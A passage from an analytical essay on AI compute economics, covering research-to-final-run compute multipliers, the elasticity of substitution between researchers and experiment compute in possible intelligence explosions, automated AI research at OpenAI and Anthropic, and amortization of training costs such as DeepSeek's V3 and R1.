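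The argument that imitation is cheaper is sound, but it applies to companies copying something that already exists. The first developer of transformative AI would have nobody to copy for the last steps, so a forecaster should give more weight to OpenAI's multiplier than to MiniMax's. MiniMax's would be more relevant to how soon other companies could catch up.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The split between experiments and final training runs can change quickly at a single company. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. But OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

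Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more useful. Epoch AI gives a rough example in which a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, so the run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

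OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, training problems and time than it had, while Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding. The need for experiments therefore limited the size of the final run. If OpenAI's final runs in 2025 cost as much in total as those in 2024, they took about 5% of research compute, and the multiplier rose from 10 to 19.

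Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute, and any further increase would then make the whole run larger. The multiplier may therefore rise while developers are learning to use a new method on small models, and fall once they trust it enough for a large run.

### Disclosures from late 2026

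Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference. In 2024, nearly three-quarters had gone to research. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, half of which is close to the $9 billion projected for research. A forecaster who starts with a company's total compute spending has to subtract inference before estimating the final runs. If research still received half of OpenAI's compute in 2026, and final runs took the same share of research compute as in 2024, the $50 billion would include $25 billion for research but only $2.4 billion for final runs.

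Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), so research compute cost at least $4.5 billion. Compute spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

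Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning.

By Denain and Wu's formula, with the same middle assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million, or at most 5% of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of the year. The comparison is loose because the company released several models and uses different chips, which may be cheaper per operation. Its largest runs may also have been bigger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that McCandlish's "most" does not rule out the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. A run of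 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov considers for Fable 5, would cost about $670 million, or up to 15% of the half-year's research compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, according to 机器之心. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If so, the multiplier would keep growing as research budgets grew. Tadepalli (2026) adds in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that companies have a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when AI makes their researchers more productive, which is another reason to expect this growth.

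### Converting a run into a budget

Cotra's medians are for one final run, while company accounts give all research compute. A forecaster who wants to compare them has to convert one into the other:

research compute needed = final run × multiplier

affordable final run = research compute ÷ multiplier

If a developer's research compute is 10 times the compute of its final training run (a multiplier of 10), 2 × 10^28 FLOP of research compute allows a final run of only 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a fifth of the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP, and the developer would need 10^29 FLOP of research compute to reach the median. Comparing research compute directly with the median would suggest that the developer had twice as much as it needed. Correcting for this raises the research compute required by 0.6 orders of magnitude with MiniMax's multiplier, 0.9 with Z.ai's and 1 with OpenAI's. The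 effect on a forecast date depends on how fast budgets grow and algorithms improve.

The multiplier of 10 compares OpenAI's research compute with all of its final training runs in a year. An estimate of the compute needed to train one transformative model should be compared with the largest run alone. GPT-4.5 took about $390 million of the $5 billion spent on research compute, which gives a multiplier of 13.

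Some budgets don't need to be converted to final-run compute. A trend line through the largest past training runs already describes final runs, so dividing it by 10 would deduct experiments that it already excludes. Cotra's spending forecast already assumes that a project costs five times as much as its final run. A forecaster who prefers OpenAI's figure should replace the 5 with a 10, which changes the result by a factor of 2, rather than multiply the two figures to get 50.

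Cotra's definition also gives researchers two to five years to experiment, while the multipliers cover one year. This makes less difference than it seems to, because budgets are growing so fast. If research compute triples every year, all the earlier years together add at most half as much as the latest one:

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

The multipliers reflect how companies chose to divide their compute, and they could have divided it differently. A developer confident in its design could put half of a year's research compute into one run, which would make the multiplier 2. Using a multiplier of 10 for a future project assumes its developers will be about as unsure of what to build as OpenAI was in 2024.

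## Whether more researchers can make up for less experiment compute

In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. With more researchers it might have needed less of this other compute, because they could have planned each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them. A forecaster who counts the search for algorithms separately has to judge how much experiment compute extra researchers can replace.

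Economists study such substitution with a production function, a formula that relates the quantities of inputs and output. The outer loop's main inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and its output is research effort, which improves algorithms. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

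When σ is 0, researchers and compute are useful only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

### Ten times the researchers

The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however many researchers and chips a company has:

effort = (g × E^r + (1 − g) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

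E is experiment compute, L is research labour, and g is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^g × L^(1 − g).

Suppose both inputs equal 1 today and have equal weight, and a developer then gets ten times as many researchers with the same compute.

- If σ = 0.5, then r = −1 and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−1)^−1 = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8.
- If σ = 2, then r = 0.5 and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)^2 = 2.08^2 ≈ 4.3.

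The gap widens as the developer adds researchers. If σ is 2, having 1,000 times as many researchers would multiply effort by about 266. If σ is 0.5, effort can never exceed twice today's level, however many researchers the developer adds.

By the same formula, the developer could keep today's pace with ten times the researchers and 53% of its compute if σ is 0.5, or 10% if σ is 1. If σ is 2, it could give up all its compute and still more than double its research effort. That can't be right, because testing a training method requires training something. A high σ can therefore hold only over a limited range.

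### Company data with two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Their estimate of σ is the slope of the line fitted to these points, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale.

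The result was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But this method treats an operation in 2024 as equal to one in 2014, although the models that researchers wanted to improve had become far larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. In the notation used earlier, this is

N = experiment compute ÷ (f × C)

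where C is the computation in a full training run and f is the fraction of it that one trial needs. The second version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on this version extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

In a simplified case, the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, full training runs grow a hundredfold, and a company buys 100 times as much experiment compute per researcher. If compute is measured in operations, the ratio of compute to researchers rises a hundredfold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, each researcher has as many as before even though the price of an experiment has risen tenfold, so σ is 0.

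Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different parts of the data and a different way of pricing compute.

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but with different compute prices the first estimate falls slightly below 1, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs, as the second does, changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input.

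The data on experiment compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. But the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so in the second version only headcount can change the number per researcher. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed, and it probably did. Rough estimates for OpenAI suggest that research compute rose from 10 times the compute used for final training runs in 2024 to 19 times in 2025. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

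These estimates can't settle the value of σ, but they show that it depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### How fast research could go on fixed compute

Much of the interest in σ comes from a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without any more hardware. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a human research team of constant size could set one off, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

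In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that compute is a weaker obstacle than this suggests. He first calculated the ceiling for several elasticities, giving labour and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
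| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Estimates for other industries mostly lie between 0.45 and 0.87. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible for AI research. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, stop bad experiments early and think of better ones to run. They could also test ideas at a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

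Davidson also doubts that the industrial estimates apply. They come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

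Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, the same improvement also makes the full-sized run more capable, so experiments near the new frontier take as much computation as before, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run no more of them.

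Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run. Davidson also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

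A reader objected that the world's total compute matters less than what each lab can do. A lab that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on experiments, enough for 500 at 0.1% of full size, so the record of the past ten years is compatible with near-frontier experiments being essential. Davidson had the impression that leading labs' training runs had also grown faster than those labs' own supply of compute, but he wasn't confident about this.

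The 2024 accounts suggest that small experiments are not scarce. If spent on nothing else, OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other research compute would have paid for only 11 more runs the size of GPT-4.5, but more than 11,000 trials at 0.1% of that size. Whether compute holds back research then depends on f, the smallest fraction of a full run at which researchers can still identify the best designs. Better researchers might reduce f by designing more informative trials, and this is probably the most important way labour can replace compute. If f falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same chips can run ten times as many useful experiments. But the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, and a trial at 0.1% of full size can miss much of a gain like that.

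Another reader pointed out a further weakness in the table of ceilings. Every ceiling is measured from today's mix of labour and compute, as if that mix were balanced. In a world with the same chips but only one slow researcher, Bob, the same calculation would limit billions of superintelligent researchers to a modest multiple of Bob's pace.

In the formula, the weight g represents the balance, and the ceiling is g^(1/r). At σ = 0.83 and equal weights, the ceiling is 32, as in the table. If labour is the scarce input and g is therefore 0.1, the ceiling rises to 100,000. If g is 0.8, it falls to about 3. For a company that minimises its costs, g equals compute's share of research spending, so a company that spends four times as much on experiment compute as on researchers has a g of 0.8 and a ceiling of about 3.

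Davidson concluded that σ in AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute makes little difference until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gave a 10–40% chance that algorithmic gains could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year on existing hardware. His range for σ is a judgement about an unmeasured quantity, but the reasons for distrusting estimates from factories are good.

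### Research labour that uses compute

Forecasts of this kind leave human researchers' thinking out of the FLOP count, but AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

labour = human researchers + (algorithm quality × inference compute) ÷ compute per AI researcher

and the cost of developing a model becomes

total = C + N × f × C + the AI researchers' own computation

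Suppose an AI system doing research uses 10^15 FLOP/s, the estimate for a human brain. Ten thousand such systems running continuously for a year would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 60% of the compute estimated for training Grok 4. A forecast that assumes automated research but leaves out this compute treats AI researchers as if they needed none to run.

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but, in Whitfill and Wu's second version, not more near-frontier experiments. Labour then grows while the number of experiments stays the same, which is why σ matters much more for AI researchers than for a company hiring people.

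A developer also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a rule in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, which sets σ at 1. If AI did all the research under this rule, the best division would give 55% of the chips to AI researchers and 45% to their experiments. The outer loop would then use 2.2 times as much computation as the experiments alone. As AI researchers need less computation to run, their share of the chips falls if σ is below 1, because a shortage of experiments soon makes additional labour less useful, and rises if σ is above 1.

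Economic models are beginning to separate the two uses of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiment compute and inference compute as distinct inputs to better algorithms, either of which can become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour as AI work gets cheaper and fewer tasks require people. It leaves shortages of experiment compute and the division of chips among all their uses to later research.

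### What AI researchers cost in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest figures on what a company's research agents use. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The organisation's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

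This cost is new. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the same disclosure in which the median was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that customer prices don't show what the agents cost OpenAI to run, and that running time is not the same as useful research. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent 12 chips for 24 hours, but the agents probably use fewer because customer prices normally include a profit. Supervision adds to the cost, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitors.

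Agents' thinking is probably still a small part of research compute. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used an average of $2,000 of agent compute a day (both numbers are assumptions), they would use $1 billion over a year of 250 working days. That is 4% of the $25 billion that research would receive in 2026 if it still got half of the company's compute. Another tenfold rise in use per researcher would bring the share to 40%, which would be too large for a forecaster to ignore.

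The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in a smaller experiment at Anthropic, nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents cost about $22.50 an hour, but they worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week. The problem had a clear numerical score, which made it much better suited to a search by agents than most research is.

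OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Agents may have helped them use compute faster, but the company's compute supply had also grown a great deal. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, new security rules cut the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

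### Whether AI labour has sped up research

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

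The 26% figure describes who does the tasks, not how much faster the work gets done or how much computation it uses, and the remaining tasks may limit overall progress. For example, Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because the other parts of the work have not sped up equally. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every program needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double the output.

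Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

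Inputs other than training compute could also have grown. Tadepalli argues that allowing for the likely growth in Anthropic's experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. This is consistent with Greenblatt's rule, which explains the reduction. Under the rule, labour has to grow by a factor of 3.5 to double software progress if experiment compute stays the same. If experiment compute grows at the same rate as labour, each only has to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 55% of 80%, or 44%.

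Both accounts could be true. If Anthropic bought more chips because agents could make good use of them, the agents caused the purchase, but they would have achieved less without the chips.

Estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5 times, and says a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8 times. Anthropic estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The higher the true figure, the more something other than labour, such as compute, limits progress.

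METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a low σ, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the removed material. A year also covers only the early part of the curve, where adding labour can produce large gains even if labour and compute are complements. At σ = 0.83 with equal weights, ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies effort by about 2.8.

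OpenAI gives no comparable estimate of its own pace. Many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July on tasks at several levels of difficulty. However, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

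The success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI measured its agents' work, while METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models improved, so the two reports can't show which company has gained more from AI labour.

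## Spreading search and pretraining costs over many models

A developer pays for a search once but can use the findings in many models. Pretraining also happens once, and a developer can build several products on the resulting network, known as a base model. Dividing a one-time cost among everything that benefits from it is called amortization:

cost of one model = (search ÷ models that use the findings) + (pretraining ÷ models built on the same base) + its own further training + its use

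Suppose a search takes 900 units of computation and pretraining a base model takes 90. The developer builds ten models on this base, and each needs 10 units of further training. (For the first model, the final run takes a tenth of the research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024.)

| | First model | Average of the ten | An eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Pretraining | 90 | 9 | 0 |
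| Further training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total before use | 1,000 | 109 | 10 |

If each model also uses 50 units to answer customers, the average rises to 159. If developers use the same findings in two more base models with ten descendants each, the search is spread over thirty models, and each model's share falls from 90 units to 30.

A developer's training total should include each base model only once. If ten models share a 90-unit base and each adds 10 units of its own, the developer performed 190 units of training, although counting the base separately for each model would give 1,000. Denain and Wu followed this rule when a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

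The number of models to divide by is a guess until those models exist. Developers may build no further models on a disappointing base model, and a search finding can become useless when a new design replaces the old one.

### Evolution's total per person

Roughly 10^11 people have ever been born, so each person's share of evolution's computation is

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^11 people = 10^30 FLOP

This is still a million times the 10^24 FLOP that one brain performs on the way to adulthood.

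The share depends on who counts as a beneficiary. If humanity lasts until 10^17 people have been born, each share will fall to 10^24 FLOP, the same as the compute used in a lifetime of learning. Counting the other animals that benefit from evolved nervous systems would make each share even smaller.

None of these averages measures how much computation it takes to produce intelligence. Nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP came before the first person, and later births have lowered the average without reducing that computation. If a forecaster took 10^30 FLOP as the requirement for the first AI system, it would be only a coincidence that the figure was close to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31.

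People inherit a genome but not what their parents learned, so each brain has to learn again. A trained AI model is a file of parameters (weights), so a copy contains everything the model learned.

DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, with public weights, in January 2025. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by that September, according to *Scientific American*'s "Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper". Most of R1's training compute went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). That is about as much computation as three human brains perform in a lifetime. It comes to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per download, which a brain performs in under five minutes.

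Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and argues that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The essay derives a simple rule for the benefit:

output ∝ (compute for use) × (compute for training)^c

Doubling the compute used to run a model allows twice as many copies to run, which doubles output. Doubling the training compute makes each copy more efficient, by an amount that depends on c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. At that value, doubling both would quadruple output. This relationship holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

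### The first system and the thousandth

The date of the first transformative system depends on the computation needed to produce it, which is 1,000 units in the example, however many models come later. The price of the thousandth model depends on the average computation per model. If a thousand models shared the same search and base, that average would be about 11 units before use, nearly all of it for further training.

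The prospect of later copies can still bring the date forward by attracting investment. An investor who expects a thousand profitable models will pay for a larger search than one who expects ten. That effect belongs in the spending forecast. A forecaster who also divides the computing requirement by a thousand counts the same benefit twice. Chips for the full 1,000 units are still needed before the first model can be finished.

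Past costs, by contrast, don't count toward a forecast date. An accountant might charge a new model for part of a search that ended two years ago, but nobody has to repeat that search. The forecast should include only the remaining search, any new pretraining and the further training.

Published findings can make much of the search unnecessary. If all the findings from the 900-unit search were already public, the first model would take 100 units instead of 1,000. But this reduction applies only to forecasts that include the search. Cotra's medians leave out the search experiments, so a forecaster who starts from them has no search compute to subtract.

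Continuing to train an existing model saves little compute when the target model needs much more training. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^28 FLOP and a developer can start from a model that took 5 × 10^26, the estimate for Grok 4. Even if all the earlier training carries over, 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP remain, only 0.02 orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. Reuse helps much more when the next model needs only a little more training than the last.

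### What DeepSeek paid for V3 and R1

DeepSeek's published costs show how much a model's total cost depends on where the count starts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the figures for the base model and V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives those for the two R1 models. Both papers assume that renting an Nvidia H800 chip costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
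|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the V3 base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending its context window | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training for V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the V3 base. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several training stages for R1.

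The two R1 models together cost $294,000, but a developer starting with nothing would also have had to pay $5.57 million for the base, for a total of $5.86 million. Averaged over V3, R1-Zero and R1, that is $1.96 million per model. The V3 base is also public, so a developer who downloads it does not have to pay the $5.57 million.

DeepSeek's cost figures also leave out the search for algorithms. The company says that V3's cost excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Two of V3's main features had already been shown to work in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, so the cost of developing them is spread over at least two generations of models. Before training R1 at full size, the company tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using a different type of chip. Its table for R1 leaves out those trials because it counts only H800 hours. If DeepSeek's research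 compute was four times its final runs, as at MiniMax, the whole programme would have cost about $23 million. With OpenAI's multiplier of 10, it would have cost about $59 million.

Post-training used a small part of R1's total training compute. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated around 20% in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost. The chip-hours above give 5%.

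### Training on an earlier model's output

V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours partly because DeepSeek already had a reasoning model from the R1 series, which it used to teach V3 to check and reflect on its answers. DeepSeek also used V3 to write and judge some of R1's training data.

DeepSeek then taught six smaller models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which were correct solutions selected from a partly trained version of R1. Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained the smaller models, and DeepSeek did not repeat the reinforcement learning. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, so three passes through them come to 13 billion tokens. The largest of the six is a version of Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Since training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the additional training took less than a thousandth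 of the compute used for pretraining.

The first developer of transformative AI would have no better model to copy, but the AI Futures Project describes a way around this. The developer uses a lot of compute to get better answers from its best model, for example by taking the most common answer from 1,000 attempts, and trains the next model to give such answers directly. DeepSeek did something similar when it generated several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. A model trained this way can do better than the typical answer of the model that produced its training answers. This works most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and less easily in work where people disagree about what a good answer is.

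When a small model is trained on data from a large model, a forecast of the small model's arrival date should count the large model's training only if the large model does not exist yet. In that case, all of the computation used to train the large model counts toward the first system, even if the large model never reaches customers.

### Shared bases at OpenAI

OpenAI has released many reasoning models in quick succession, but outsiders have to guess which ones share a base model. The AI Futures Project did so by comparing the models' prices and knowledge cutoff dates. Its best guess is that OpenAI built o1 and the o3 announced in December 2024 on GPT-4o, but built the o3 released in April 2025 on the cheaper GPT-4.1. The method can mislead, since the group also expected GPT-5's base model to be about as large as GPT-4.5 or larger, and Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 very likely took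 less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lists five earlier releases in the series: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. These may not all have had the same base, since "fully retrained" doesn't rule out earlier partial retraining. If they did, Epoch AI's rough figures for a reasoning model, $20 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, would put the cost of the first model at $22 million and the average cost of the five at $6 million.

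Sharing a base model saves a smaller part of the total as further training grows. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its previous reasoning model. If further training in the ten-model example rose from 10 units to 100 per model, the average model would take 199 units before use, and its share of the pretraining would be less than 5% of that. The developer would have to use those 100 units again for every new model, unless it continued training from the previous one.

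OpenAI still trained its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips in Texas, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI also said that other models played a significant part in supervising the training, which was new for the company. Earlier models may therefore have reduced the human work, but they did not remove the need for a record amount of compute.

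### Longer training for models in heavy use

So far the formula has treated use as a separate cost, but a developer can reduce it by spending more on training. A smaller model takes less computation per answer, and training it on more data can make it as good as a larger one. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the best balance with this formula:

total FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens in use

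Use overtakes training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it did in training. For Llama 3, that is 45 trillion tokens. If a billion people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in 45 days.

DeepMind's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data ignores this later use. In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants a model as good as one with 13 billion parameters trained by that rule, and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters for longer saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17%. The rest of the sum follows from the formula:

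| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Use | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Total | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The saving can be larger for better models that are used more heavily. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the developer can train one with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much data and save 28%.

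Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 small models to check whether the extra data would keep helping. Performance was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried and far above the usual 20 or so. But it improved more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict, so the calculation probably overstates the savings at extreme ratios. The developer also has to predict demand before training begins.

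This strategy reduces the average computation per answer but delays the first system, because the developer performs more computation before the model exists. A developer who wants to reach a given level of ability as early as possible might instead train the model less and let it use more computation on each problem.

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed ways to trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa, including longer training, search and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could save around one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference. Saving that much on training takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence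 Research Institute (MIRI).

### Reasoning at the time of use in 2025 and 2026

This trade became routine with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and so use many more tokens per question. In MIRI's comparison on a set of difficult science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute reached the same score by using 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, about 14 times as many.

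According to the AI Futures Project, the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 used about 100 times as much compute per task on one test as the version released in April 2025, and the two scored differently. The group thinks the December version was too expensive to sell. A developer can therefore demonstrate an ability some time before it can offer it to many people.

This difference matters for transformative AI because Cotra's definition requires an effect on the whole economy, and one very expensive copy would not have that effect. Suppose training takes 10^28 FLOP and the economy needs a million copies, each running at 10^16 FLOP/s, Cotra's estimate for a brain-sized model. In a year they would use

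10^6 copies × 10^16 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^29 FLOP

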